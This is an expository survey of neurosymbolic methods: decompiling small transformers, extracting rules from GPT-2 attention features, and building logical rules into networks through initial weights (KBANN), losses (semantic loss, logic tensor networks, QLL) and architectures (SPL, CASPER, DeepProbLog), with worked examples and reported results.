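One of the algorithmic tasks on which no model generalised was deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s, which needs only a two-state automaton. The best model was right on 94% of inputs at training lengths but only 63% of the longest ones, where guessing would score about 50%. Averages are poorly suited to this task because one extra 1 in a string of 100 symbols barely changes the proportion of 1s but reverses the answer. The three formal languages on which the transformers failed to generalise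 are among the seven that Weiss and colleagues recovered from recurrent networks in under two seconds.

In the five languages where a model generalised but could not be decompiled, replacing layer normalisation with a constant changed the outputs too much. One of the five is a simple language, the set of strings without three 0s in a row. A model may therefore have a simple method even when this procedure fails to decompile it.

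Generalisation and decompilation don't always go together either. Huang and colleagues trained ten models from different random starts on each of the eight algorithmic tasks. Of these 80 models, 56 generalised and 56 could be decompiled, but they were not the same 56. On the interleaved majority task, two models could be decompiled although none generalised. On one copying task, all ten generalised but only seven could be decompiled.

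The test may account for some of the link. A program has to match the model on inputs of up to 150 tokens, and a model that doesn't generalise can give erratic outputs at those lengths. Huang and colleagues took six models that were at least 99.4% accurate up to 50 tokens but failed on much longer inputs, and required a match only up to 50. Three could then be decompiled. For the other three, almost no outputs matched even at these lengths once layer normalisation was replaced. A model can therefore perform a task almost perfectly within a limited range even though this method can't recover a program from it.

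### Rules for the features of a language model

Each of these models learned a single task. Huang and colleagues contrast their programs with circuits, the sets of connections that other researchers have traced in language models. A circuit usually applies to one input template and shows which parts of the model matter, but not what each one does. *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) also looks for general rules, but in GPT-2 small, a language model trained on ordinary text. It describes individual features, recurring patterns that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, finds in the model's internal numbers.

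A feature in a head's output depends on two kinds of score. The value score measures how much an earlier feature k raises or lowers it. The attention score measures how strongly a feature q at the current position draws the head's weight towards k. Together they give three kinds of rule:

- A skip-gram rule activates a feature when one pattern follows another, with anything in between. One feature in the first layer responds to "If … then".
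- An absence rule suppresses a feature that would otherwise be active. Another first-layer feature responds to "://" followed by "com", as in a web address, unless "twitter" also appears. The value score of "twitter" is almost zero (−0.007, against 0.119 for "://"), so it works mainly by drawing attention away from "://".
- A counting rule depends on how often something occurs. One feature tends to be more active when the word "games" appears several times.

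People usually interpret a feature by reading texts that activate it strongly. This method easily misses absence rules, because texts in which "twitter" suppressed the feature would not be among those they read.

GPT-2 small has about 604 million possible pairs of input features for each output feature. Friedman and colleagues keep the 100 earlier features with the highest value scores and, for each of these, the 100 current features with the highest attention scores. They then rank the resulting 10,000 pairs by their weights or effect on the output feature in sample texts.

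They tested the rules by using them to predict whether a feature would be active at a given point in a text. They report that about 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well, though the predictions were generally worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy because the positive examples were the texts that activated a feature most strongly, while the negative examples were random texts in which it was inactive. Few of the negative examples resembled the positive ones closely enough to cause false alarms.

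Absence rules complicate these predictions. Between 5% and 25% of texts that fit a skip-gram rule also contained a feature that could suppress the result. Adding a suppressing word to texts lowered the output feature's activity, and each extra copy lowered it further. The researchers' estimates of how many features have an absence rule range from over a quarter to a majority.

The rules leave out much of the model. They predict whether a feature is active but not how strongly, and they assume that one feature at each position determines the match. They don't cover the networks that process each position after attention, or how heads combine. The output features also have no names, so a rule can show when a feature becomes active but not what it represents.

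### From small models to large ones

One reason for optimism is that some mechanisms from small models, such as the induction head, also occur in large ones. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) gives another example, from a model trained on sequences in which the third token repeats either the first or the second. Swapping internal values between the two kinds of sequence revealed three heads whose outputs carried the rule regardless of which tokens appeared. These heads behaved like those already found in large pretrained models. Huang and colleagues think that language models may contain short programs for individual tasks, even though a whole model probably can't be reduced to one.

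Some results already come from larger models. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026), a language model wrote Python programs to predict where attention heads attend in GPT-2 and two Llama-type models with about 1 and 3 billion parameters. Fewer than 1,000 programs covered the heads, with a median overlap of up to 70% between predicted and actual attention on simple stories. When programs replaced a quarter of the heads, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16% on average. The programs have the usual problems of surrogates because they imitate the heads and are not derived from their parameters. They also predict only where a head attends, not what the model does with the information.

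Huang and colleagues' successes may not extend to large language models, because they come from tasks that have short solutions, and mostly from models that had learned them. Language models also have to store facts, grammar and habits of style, which may have no short program. Huang and colleagues could not decompile three of the six models that were nearly perfect at their training lengths, and a large model could contain many mechanisms like the ones in those three.

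Size is another reason for doubt. GPT-2 small, which is far smaller than current models, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so by Huang and colleagues' formula its full translation would have about 6 × 10³² lines. Pruning avoids writing out all of them, but no one knows how many it would have to keep. Friedman and colleagues' method finds 2,048 features per head, or about 295,000 in all. At 100 rules per feature, the attention heads alone would need over 29 million rules.

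Errors could also accumulate. If an answer depended on ten subprograms, each matching the model 90% of the time with independent errors, all ten would match only about 35% of the time. The evidence so far therefore gives more support to looking for programs behind particular skills of a large model, such as copying or sorting, than to expecting a readable program for the whole model.

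## Knowledge written into starting weights and training losses

Every method so far looks for rules in a network that has already learned from examples. People often know some rules in advance. They can choose starting weights that make the network follow these rules before training begins, or they can add a penalty for violations to the loss (also called the cost function). In both cases, gradient descent then adjusts the weights as usual and can override a rule wherever that lowers the total loss.

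### Rules as starting weights

*Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes how KBANN, the program that built the networks for MofN, translates rules into a network's units, links and starting weights. Known facts become input units, intermediate conclusions become hidden units and final conclusions become output units. Each condition in a rule becomes a link, with a starting weight of 4 if the condition must be true and −4 if it must be false.

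For a rule that joins its conditions with "and", the threshold is (P − ½) × 4, where P is the number of conditions that must be true. The rule B ∧ C → A has two, so its threshold is 6. The units use the logistic curve, which gives these outputs:

| B | C | Weighted sum | Sum minus threshold | Output of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
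| 1 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 0.88 |

Adding the condition ¬D would add a link with a weight of −4 and leave the threshold at 6. A true D would then lower the sum from 8 to 4 and turn A off. If several rules lead to the same conclusion, KBANN gives each rule its own hidden unit and connects these to a unit with a threshold of 2, so any one of them can turn it on. It can't connect all the conditions directly to one unit, because half the conditions of one rule and half of another might then turn the unit on.

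Expert rules are usually incomplete, so KBANN also adds inputs that the rules don't mention and connects neighbouring levels with extra links whose weights are close to zero. These links barely affect the outputs at first, but training can strengthen them.

Suppose training lowers C's weight from 4 to 1, the threshold from 6 to 3, and the weight of D's new link from 0 to −3. If B is true and D is false, the sum is at least 4, so A turns on whether or not C is true. If D is true, the sum is at most 4 + 1 − 3 = 2, so A stays off. The rule B ∧ C → A has become B ∧ ¬D → A, but the unit still has the same label.

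Towell and Shavlik had to replace the usual squared error with cross-entropy to make such revisions possible. KBANN's networks start with confident outputs, close to 0 or 1, even when they are wrong. With squared error, the correction to a logistic unit with output a is proportional to a(1 − a), which is tiny for such outputs. Cross-entropy, a loss based on the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, cancels this factor, so confident mistakes produce large corrections.

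### How much the promoter rules helped

The promoter rules define a promoter through intermediate conclusions such as "contact", which holds if a sequence has suitable letters in both of the stretches about 10 and 35 letters before the gene. Taken literally, the rules are too strict to recognise any of the promoters in the data, but they were still useful as starting weights. KBANN needed about 15 training examples to come within five percentage points of the error rate it reached with 80, while an ordinary network needed more than 50. KBANN's error rate was about 20 points lower than the ordinary network's with very few examples, and about four points lower with 80.

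KBANN also did better than programs that revise the rules directly. After 80 training examples, its error rate was 7.5%, compared with 14.2% for FOCL, which adds and deletes conditions in the written rules.

KBANN's advantage over an ordinary network can disappear with more training data. On splice junctions, where the starting rules were sparser, KBANN was about two points worse after training on the largest set. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the rules may have kept the network from finding a very different and better solution.

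They also tested which part of the translation helps. Networks with KBANN's layout but random weights learned more slowly than KBANN and made more errors. Ordinary networks initially linked only to the letters named in the rules, plus a few others, beat fully connected ones but not KBANN. The benefit therefore seems to come from combining the layout with the weights.

In another experiment, they damaged the rules before translating them. KBANN still outperformed an ordinary network when they added one irrelevant condition for every two real ones, but it did worse when they reversed 30% of the conditions, so that "A" became "not A". Training can therefore correct many bad rules, but it can also alter good ones.

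### A loss based on probability

A rule in the loss applies throughout training and can be added to a network with any layout. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, consider a network that outputs a probability for each of several true-or-false statements. Suppose each statement is set to true or false at random, independently, with these probabilities. The more likely the result is to obey the rule, the lower the semantic loss.

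The probability of one particular combination is the product of pᵢ for each true statement and 1 − pᵢ for each false one. Two different combinations can't both occur, so the probability of obeying the rule is the sum over all the combinations that it allows. Taking the negative logarithm gives

semantic loss = −log Σ (∏ pᵢ over true statements × ∏ (1 − pᵢ) over false statements)

where Σ adds up the allowed combinations. The loss is 0 if the outputs are certain to obey the rule, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

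For example, a classifier with three classes should choose exactly one. Suppose its outputs are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The rule allows three combinations:

- only the first is true: 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.378
- only the second is true: 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.108
- only the third is true: 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.028

The total is 0.514, so the loss is −ln 0.514, or about 0.67. Outputs of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 would lower the loss to about 0.20. Outputs of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05 would give the same loss even if the first class is correct, because the rule doesn't specify which class to choose.

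With the logarithm, the formula reduces to −log p₁ when the rule is just "statement 1 is true". This is the cross-entropy for an ordinary labelled example. Xu and colleagues require this match and set other requirements, including that a stricter rule never has a lower loss. They prove that the semantic loss is the only function that meets all of them, apart from multiplication by a constant.

During training, they multiply the semantic loss by a chosen weight and add it to the ordinary loss. Because the new term doesn't use the correct answer, the network can also learn from unlabelled examples. In 2018 this gave results close to or above those of ladder networks, then a leading method for learning from few labels. These are accuracies on images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothes (Fashion-MNIST) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10):

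| Dataset | Labelled examples | Ordinary network | With semantic loss | Ladder network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 78.5% | 98.4% | 98.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100 | 69.5% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 77.1% | 81.8% | 79.6% |

When every label was available, the semantic loss made almost no difference. Much of its benefit on MNIST may come from rewarding confident predictions, since a simpler penalty on uncertain ones achieved about nine-tenths of the same improvement, reaching 96.3% accuracy with 100 labels.

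More complicated rules give a better test of how much the logic helps. Xu and colleagues trained a network to find the shortest path between two points on a four-by-four grid with some links missing. The rule required the chosen links to form a valid path between those points. Adding the semantic loss raised the share of valid paths from 7.0% to 69.9%, and the share of entirely correct answers from 5.6% to 28.5%. About 30% of answers still broke the rule, and another 41% obeyed it but gave the wrong path.

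Long rules can allow too many combinations to add up one by one, so Xu and colleagues convert each rule into a circuit, in which multiplication replaces "and" and addition replaces "or". Calculating the loss then takes time proportional to the circuit's size, although some rules are hard to convert.

Violations remain because the rule affects only training. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a network trained with semantic loss gives its most probable answer at test time without checking it against the rule.

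### Degrees of truth

Some rules apply to every member of a group, such as "if x smokes and x is a friend of y, then y smokes". Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, handle these rules by giving formulas degrees of truth, as Łukasiewicz logic does. A neural network can supply the degree to which a property such as "smokes" holds for each person. Negation is again 1 − a, but the other connectives are usually
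- a ∧ b = ab
- a ∨ b = a + b − ab
- a → b = 1 − a + ab

Suppose a bank's network reads account statements and rates an applicant 0.9 for "unstable income" but only 0.2 for "high risk". The rule "unstable income → high risk" then has a truth value of 1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. Training adjusts the network to raise that value.

For this rule, the semantic loss would also use a probability of 0.28. The two methods can differ when a statement appears more than once in a formula. "Exactly one of three" can be written as "at least one, and no two together", or as a list of the three allowed combinations joined by "or". For the outputs 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the connectives above give 0.56 for the first version and 0.46 for the second. The semantic loss uses a probability of 0.514 for both, because it depends only on which combinations a rule allows. Xu and colleagues tried another set of fuzzy connectives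 on this rule and found that one version gave the same value for every prediction, which made it useless for training.

A rule that begins "for all" needs a way to combine the truths u₁ to uₙ of its individual cases. Badreddine and colleagues use

1 − (((1 − u₁)ᵖ + … + (1 − uₙ)ᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p increases it approaches the lowest value. If a rule is completely true for nine cases and completely false for one, its truth is 0.90 with p = 1, 0.68 with p = 2 and 0.32 with p = 6. With p = 2 and one exception in a thousand cases, the truth is 0.97. Training rarely makes every formula completely true, so Badreddine and colleagues count a formula as true if its truth is above a chosen threshold. A "for all" statement can therefore count as true despite some exceptions. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor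 Networks* (2026) uses the same calculation for business processes such as loan applications, where a single exception could affect someone's loan.

### Obeying a rule by avoiding its condition

An implication is also true when its condition is false, so the bank's network could satisfy the rule "unstable income → high risk" by never rating anyone's income as unstable.

Gradient descent can favour satisfying a rule by lowering the truth value of its condition. Suppose the rule is "unstable income implies high risk", with "unstable income" at 0.5 and "high risk" at 0.2. Raising "high risk" by 0.01 increases the rule's truth by 0.005, but lowering "unstable income" by 0.01 increases it by 0.008. Lowering the condition has the larger effect whenever the two values add up to less than 1.

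Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, use handwritten digits to demonstrate the problem. They removed the labels from all the training images of 6s and added the rule "if the image turned upside down is a 9, then the image is a 6". With DL2, an existing method for turning rules into losses, the network satisfied the rule by no longer recognising upside-down 6s as 9s, without learning what a 6 looks like. Li and colleagues add adjustable weights for the two ways of satisfying the rule (making the condition false or making the conclusion true) and learn which way suits each image. Their network reached 98.8% accuracy, similar to that of a network trained with all the labels.

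*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes this failure from one in which a network uses its concepts but gives them the wrong meanings. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) analyse the latter, a kind of reasoning shortcut, in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*.

### When a low loss means that the rule holds

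Even if a network learns the intended solution, its loss rarely reaches zero. In *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) call a logical loss sound if a low value guarantees that the network obeys the rule, and complete if a network that obeys the rule always has a low value. DL2's loss has been proven to be exactly 0 if and only if the rule holds, but Capucci and colleagues consider this of little use because in practice the loss is never exactly 0.

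The semantic loss can be small even when the rounded outputs break the rule. If the rule is "not all three statements are true" and each output is 0.6, the probability of breaking the rule is 0.6³ = 0.216, so the loss is −log 0.784, or about 0.24. But rounding each output to true or false makes all three statements true, which breaks the rule. The earlier outputs of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 had a higher loss, 0.67, yet they round to a valid choice of one class.

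A sufficiently low semantic loss guarantees that the rounded answer obeys the rule. With n outputs, the rounded answer always has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ, so if it breaks the rule, the loss must be at least −log(1 − 1/2ⁿ). This limit is 0.13 for three outputs but about 0.00000006 for the 24 links in the four-by-four grid, which is too small to be useful. The guarantee also covers only the input for which the loss was calculated.

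Quantitative linear logic, or QLL, uses a different scale, on which negative numbers mean true, positive numbers mean false and lower is always truer. The comparison "score a is at least score b" becomes b − a. A number p controls how closely the connectives follow strict logic:

- x and y = (1/p) log(eᵖˣ + eᵖʸ)
- x or y = −(1/p) log(e⁻ᵖˣ + e⁻ᵖʸ)

As p increases, "and" approaches the larger of the two numbers and "or" approaches the smaller. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) prove in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* that, in this limit, a rule holds for an input exactly when the rule's value is 0 or less.

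Training uses a finite p because the strict versions send a correction to only one of the two parts. This introduces an error of up to (log 2)/p for each connective, or 0.14 when p is 5. Despite this error, a value of 0 or less for "and" still proves that both parts hold. But an "or" of two false comparisons can look true. For example, if both have values of 0.1, they combine to about −0.04.

Capucci and colleagues respond by replacing yes-or-no satisfaction with degrees. They prove that e^(−loss) equals the strength of the best proof of the rule in their logic, given the network's outputs for one input. A loss of 2 corresponds to a strength of 0.14 and a loss of 0 to a strength of 1, so lowering the loss always increases the degree to which the rule is satisfied. This gives every value of the loss a logical meaning, but an engineer checking whether the rule has exceptions still needs a yes-or-no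 answer. The theorem also doesn't cover rules about infinitely many inputs, such as every slightly altered version of an image.

Flinkow and colleagues tested how well such losses work for these rules. One rule was that the correct digit must keep the highest score however an image changes, provided that no pixel changes by more than 0.2. During training, a search looked for the worst change to each image. Afterwards, they tested the networks with a similar search, called an attack, and with the solver Marabou, which tries to prove the rule for all permitted changes to an image. These are averages over five training runs on MNIST:

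| Loss | Accuracy | Images that withstood the attack | Images with a proof | Undecided after 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gödel fuzzy logic | 97.5% | 94.7% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Product fuzzy logic | 97.6% | 94.3% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| QLL | 96.1% | 67.7% | 46.0% | 30.0% |

The networks trained with fuzzy logic looked safest under attack, but Marabou found violations for more than 99% of the images it checked. The attack follows the slope of the logical loss, but the fuzzy losses are flat wherever the rule already holds, so the attack has no slope to follow toward a violation.

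QLL did much better, although its share of proved images had a standard deviation of 23 points across runs. On a rule that networks should not confuse clothing with footwear, 87.2% of images had a proof with QLL (the paper's introduction gives 97.4%) and 31.0% with DL2. On a rule about which faces of a die can be visible together, only 14.7% had a proof with QLL. Flinkow and colleagues have no proof linking the value of the training loss to whether the exact rule holds, so an engineer still has to run a verifier.

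Physical laws can also serve as loss terms, as in physics-informed neural networks. Suppose a network predicts the temperature T of a cup of coffee at time t, in a room at 20 °C. Newton's law of cooling sets the slope of T at −k(T − 20). If k is 0.05 per minute and the coffee is at 60 °C, it should be cooling by 2 degrees a minute. If differentiating the network's prediction gives a slope of −1.5 instead of −2, the squared difference of 0.25 is added to the loss. Training adds up these penalties at many chosen times, including times with no measurements, so a few thermometer readings may be enough to fit the whole curve. But the law remains a soft constraint, because the average penalty can be low even when errors are large at a few of the chosen times, and the loss doesn't directly penalize errors at the times in between.

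### Fewer violations without clearer reasons

Prior knowledge can thus reduce the data a network needs and the number of rules it breaks, but it doesn't make the network readable. Towell and Shavlik state that people can't understand the concepts KBANN learns, even though each network starts as a set of labelled rules. They describe a penalty for moving weights away from their starting values, which should help keep the labels accurate, but they didn't use it in these experiments. Such a penalty also makes it harder for training to correct a bad rule.

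Semantic loss gives a reader even less to examine, because it depends only on the network's outputs. Networks A and B, which flagged the same loan files by different methods, would receive the same penalty under any rule about their answers, so the loss can't favour a network that applies the rule internally.

Similarly, a network trained with the bank's bankruptcy rule as a soft constraint may reject a bankrupt applicant because of large debts, which often accompany bankruptcy. If the bank changes only the bankruptcy entry and the network still rejects the applicant, citing the bankruptcy rule as the reason for the rejection would be misleading.

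## Constraints and logic built into the architecture

Engineers can prevent the violations that a soft constraint still allows by building the rule into how the network computes every prediction. In some designs the rule only removes forbidden answers, while in others a logic program derives the answer from what the network recognises.

### Removing the forbidden answers

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, introduce a final layer, the SPL, that can replace the last layer of an ordinary classifier. It starts with the probability q(y) that the network gives to each complete answer y, meaning one combination of true and false outputs. It multiplies q(y) by c(y), which is 1 if y obeys the rule and 0 if it doesn't, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1:

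p(y) = q(y) × c(y) / Z

Here Z is the total of q(y) × c(y) over all answers.

The three-class classifier with independent outputs of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has eight possible answers, and the rule "exactly one is true" allows three of them:

| Answer | q | c | q × c | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first is true | 0.378 | 1 | 0.378 | 0.74 |
| Only the second is true | 0.108 | 1 | 0.108 | 0.21 |
| Only the third is true | 0.028 | 1 | 0.028 | 0.05 |
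| The other five answers together | 0.486 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Z is 0.514. It is the same sum that appears in the semantic loss, which rewards the network for raising it, while the SPL divides by it. The network put almost half its probability on forbidden answers, but the SPL can't output any of them. The SPL also fixes the earlier case in which three outputs of 0.6 all rounded to true, violating "not all three are true". That answer now has a probability of 0, and the three answers with two true statements tie as the most likely, at 18% each.

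A rule can also refer to the input. Suppose the bank builds in its bankruptcy rule. Approval then has a probability of 0 for every bankrupt applicant, so the bank can truthfully say that bankruptcy alone was enough for a refusal. Comparing q with p shows whether the rule changed the outcome. If refusal had a probability of 0.3 under q, the rule changed it, but at 0.95 the network would have refused the loan anyway. For applicants who are not bankrupt, the rule removes nothing, and the reasons for a refusal are still hidden in the network.

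### How circuits shorten the sum

With n true-or-false outputs, Z can have up to 2ⁿ terms. Like the semantic loss, the SPL avoids adding them one by one by using a circuit, which saves work by reusing intermediate results. For "exactly one is true", two running totals are enough:

| Output added | None true so far | Exactly one true so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54 |
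| 0.1 | 0.28 × 0.9 = 0.252 | 0.54 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.1 = 0.514 |

The last total is Z. The method works because each multiplication combines separate outputs and each addition combines cases that can't both occur, so the circuit counts nothing twice. The saving is small here but can be much larger. For example, about 8.4 million combinations of 24 outputs have an even number of true outputs, and two running totals, one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far", cover them all in 24 steps.

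The network's probabilities can also come from a circuit. Independent outputs can't represent a preference such as "both links or neither", so Ahmed and colleagues let q be a weighted mixture of several independent predictions, or a larger circuit. If the two circuits divide the outputs into groups in the same way, the time to calculate Z grows with the product of their sizes.

Some rules have no known small circuit. The rule for valid paths on a 12-by-12 map, for example, compiled to a circuit of size 10¹⁰. Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*, explain why a general shortcut is unlikely. Calculating Z exactly is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Even estimating Z within a guaranteed margin is NP-hard, and they prove the same for the gradients needed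 for training.

### Valid answers that are still wrong

Ahmed and colleagues compared the SPL with an ordinary network and with the semantic loss on three tasks: the shortest-path task on a four-by-four grid, predicting how a person would rank four types of sushi given their ranking of six others, and finding the route with the lowest total weight across a map from the video game Warcraft II.

| Task | Method | Obeys the rule | Entirely correct |
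|---|---|---|---|
| Grid path | Ordinary network | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Grid path | Semantic loss | 75.2% | 28.5% |
| Grid path | SPL | 100% | 37.6% |
| Sushi ranking | Ordinary network | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Sushi ranking | Semantic loss | 69.8% | 15.0% |
| Sushi ranking | SPL | 100% | 20.8% |
| Warcraft route | Ordinary network | 56.9% | 55.0% |
| Warcraft route | Semantic loss | 61.2% | 59.4% |
| Warcraft route | SPL | 100% | 78.2% |

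(Xu and colleagues had reported 69.9% valid grid paths for the semantic loss, not 75.2%.)

The SPL gave the most correct answers on every task, but it guarantees only that an answer obeys the rule, not that it is correct. All its sushi rankings were valid, but 79% were wrong. On the Warcraft maps, it got 96.3% of individual squares right, slightly fewer than the ordinary network's 97.7%. This can happen because a broken path may be wrong in only one square, while a valid detour can differ from the best route in many.

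Larger problems need a method that takes less computation. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) avoids the sum by settling the outputs one at a time, in an order the user chooses. Before training, it works out which early choices would leave no allowed value for a later output. At prediction time, if the network's most probable value for an output is forbidden, CASPER shifts just enough probability to make the likeliest allowed value rank first. For example, if the network gives three colours 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 but the rule allows only the first, the new values are 0.405, 0.395 and 0.2. On 30-by-30 Warcraft maps, CASPER's paths were always valid, while the exact methods timed out and the approximate ones produced valid paths less than 7% of the time.

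The drawback of this faster method is that an early choice can force a bad later one. Suppose two outputs have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.95 and the rule forbids both from being true. CASPER would settle the first as true, which forces the second to be false. An SPL would compare whole answers and give a probability of 88% to the one in which only the second is true. Training through the layer, or choosing a better order, may make such cases rare. CASPER also can't be fast for every rule, because just finding an allowed answer can be as hard as solving the logic puzzles in Wurm's proof. It does that work in advance, and the number of rules it derives can grow exponentially.

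### A logic program with a network inside

An SPL checks answers against a rule. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) presents a programming language that instead uses rules to work out the answer. A program consists of facts with probabilities and rules for combining them, and a neural network can supply the probabilities.

Their best-known example is MNIST addition. The input is two images of handwritten digits, and the only training label is the sum of the digits, so the individual images have no labels. The program's one rule is that the sum of images X and Y is Z if X shows A, Y shows B, and A + B = Z.

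Suppose the images show 3 and 5, with the label 8. The network reads each image separately and outputs ten probabilities. For the first image it gives 0.5 to the digit 3, 0.3 to 8 and 0.2 to 2. For the second it gives 0.6 to 5, 0.3 to 6 and 0.1 to 0. DeepProbLog then lists every proof that the sum is 8, from 0 + 8 to 8 + 0. Three of the nine have a probability above zero:

| Proof | First image | Second image | Probability | Share of total |
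|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 77% |
| 2 + 6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 15% |
| 8 + 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 8% |

DeepProbLog compiles the proofs into a circuit that multiplies the probabilities within each proof and adds the results across proofs. The probability of 8 is therefore 0.39, and the loss is −ln 0.39, or about 0.94.

The circuit also calculates the rate at which the total changes with each digit's probability. For a 3 in the first image, the rate is 0.6, the probability of the 5 that must go with it. The rates for 2 and 8 are 0.3 and 0.1. The network's last step, softmax, turns ten scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Once the calculation includes this step, the correction to each score is the digit's share of the proofs minus its current probability. This gives 0.77 − 0.5 = +0.27 for 3, −0.05 for 2 and −0.22 for 8. Ordinary gradient descent then uses these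 corrections to update the weights.

The network learned faster this way and scored higher than one that classified the pair of images directly into the 19 possible sums. Manhaeve and colleagues also trained on single digits and tested on three-digit numbers, which required only a small change to the program. Another program contained a sorting method but left a network to learn when to swap two numbers. After training on lists of two to six numbers, it sorted lists of 64 with 100% accuracy.

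The number of proofs grows quickly. If the images show 1720 and 2196, the sum 3916 has 3,917 proofs. An untrained network that gives every digit a probability of 0.1 would give these proofs a total probability of about 0.00004, so a program that guessed all eight digits at random would hit one about once in 26,000 tries. Maene and colleagues found that gradients estimated from such guesses were useless at the start of training on four-digit sums. The estimates became accurate after about 700 steps with exact gradients, once the network was confident about most digits. But on large problems, the network may need to get almost everything right before guessing gives usable gradients, and it can't learn that much without them.

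### Which part of the explanation is logic

If DeepProbLog outputs 8 for a pair of digit images, the explanation can be "the first image is a 3, the second is a 5, and 3 + 5 = 8". The program really did perform the addition through logic, but the digits came from a network with about 44,000 parameters, which is as opaque as any other. Manhaeve and colleagues write that the logic and the network each treat the other "as a black box". The explanation therefore covers only the steps after the network has turned pixels into digits, and the network can misread a digit even when the addition is correct.

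Explanations of even the logical part can mislead, because an answer's probability combines all its proofs. Suppose the network gives each image a 0.4 chance of being a 1 and a 0.3 chance each of being a 2 or a 3. The most likely pair is 1 and 1, but the most likely sum is 4, with a probability of 0.33 from three proofs (1 + 3, 2 + 2 and 3 + 1). Each of those proofs has a probability of at most 0.12, so showing a user only one would misrepresent why the program answered 4.

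A built-in rule is still an improvement over an extracted one. Changing the addition rule in DeepProbLog changes every answer that depends on it, whereas a rule taken from a surrogate model may not correspond to anything in the network.

### Rules written by language models

All these designs need someone to write the rules formally. Bortolotti and colleagues used language models to do this. They described 18 tasks in ordinary English, named the variables, and prompted open-weight models with 8 to 117 billion parameters to write the formal rules.

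They first used expert-written rules to compare hard enforcement by an SPL with soft enforcement by the semantic loss. Each cell below gives the results for no rule, the soft rule and the hard rule, in that order. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed answers and false ones.

| Task | Answers that obey the rule | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi ranking | 6% / 88% / 100% | 76% / 72% / 70% | 0.16 / 0.18 / 0.29 |
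| Sudoku from images | 11% / 23% / 100% | 88% / 93% / 90% | 0.74 / 0.85 / 0.79 |
| Warcraft, 4-by-4 | 86% / 91% / 100% | 91% / 90% / 94% | 0.78 / 0.77 / 0.87 |
| Road scenes | 65% / 81% / 100% | 94% / 94% / 94% | 0.27 / 0.28 / 0.31 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 63% / 70% / 100% | 99% / 99% / 99% | 0.52 / 0.53 / 0.35 |

Accuracy is misleading here because most outputs should be false. A sushi model that marked all 16 outputs false would score 75% without ranking anything. Hard enforcement gave the best F1 on three of the five tasks but a much worse F1 on CIFAR-100, where the rule is that each photograph belongs to exactly one of 100 classes. An SPL must assign a class to every photograph, while the other networks can leave all 100 outputs off when their confidence is low. That probably explains many of the SPL's false positives, although it also missed more of the correct classes.

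With detailed descriptions, the strongest of the language models, gpt-oss-120b, wrote usable rules for all 18 tasks, and its rules for 16 of them were logically equivalent to the experts' rules. With vaguer descriptions, its rules were usable for 16 tasks but equivalent for only nine. Stronger models may do better, but a vague description can leave out information that no model could recover.

Rules that allowed too many combinations did little harm. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs with ten classes, two models wrote rules that allowed about 19 times as many combinations as the experts' rule, and F1 fell by 0.06 to 0.07. F1 fell by a similar amount with rules equivalent to the experts' rule, so the extra combinations probably didn't cause the drop. Equivalent rules can compile to different circuits, which may be easier or harder to train.

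Rules that excluded valid answers were much worse, especially under hard enforcement. For a task about comparing shapes in two pictures, gpt-oss-120b wrote a rule that allowed only 2% of the valid combinations. With this rule, the SPL's F1 was 0.45, compared with 0.81 with the experts' rule. With the semantic loss, the same rule lowered F1 only from 0.79 to 0.70, because the network could ignore the rule where it conflicted with the training labels.

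The worst case came from road scenes, where a smaller model, qwen3-8b, wrote a rule that forbade valid answers and allowed invalid ones. An SPL is a hard constraint that guarantees predictions satisfy the rule as written, including its mistakes, and with this rule every prediction broke the experts' rules. With the semantic loss, 38% of predictions satisfied the experts' rules, and with no rule, 65% did.

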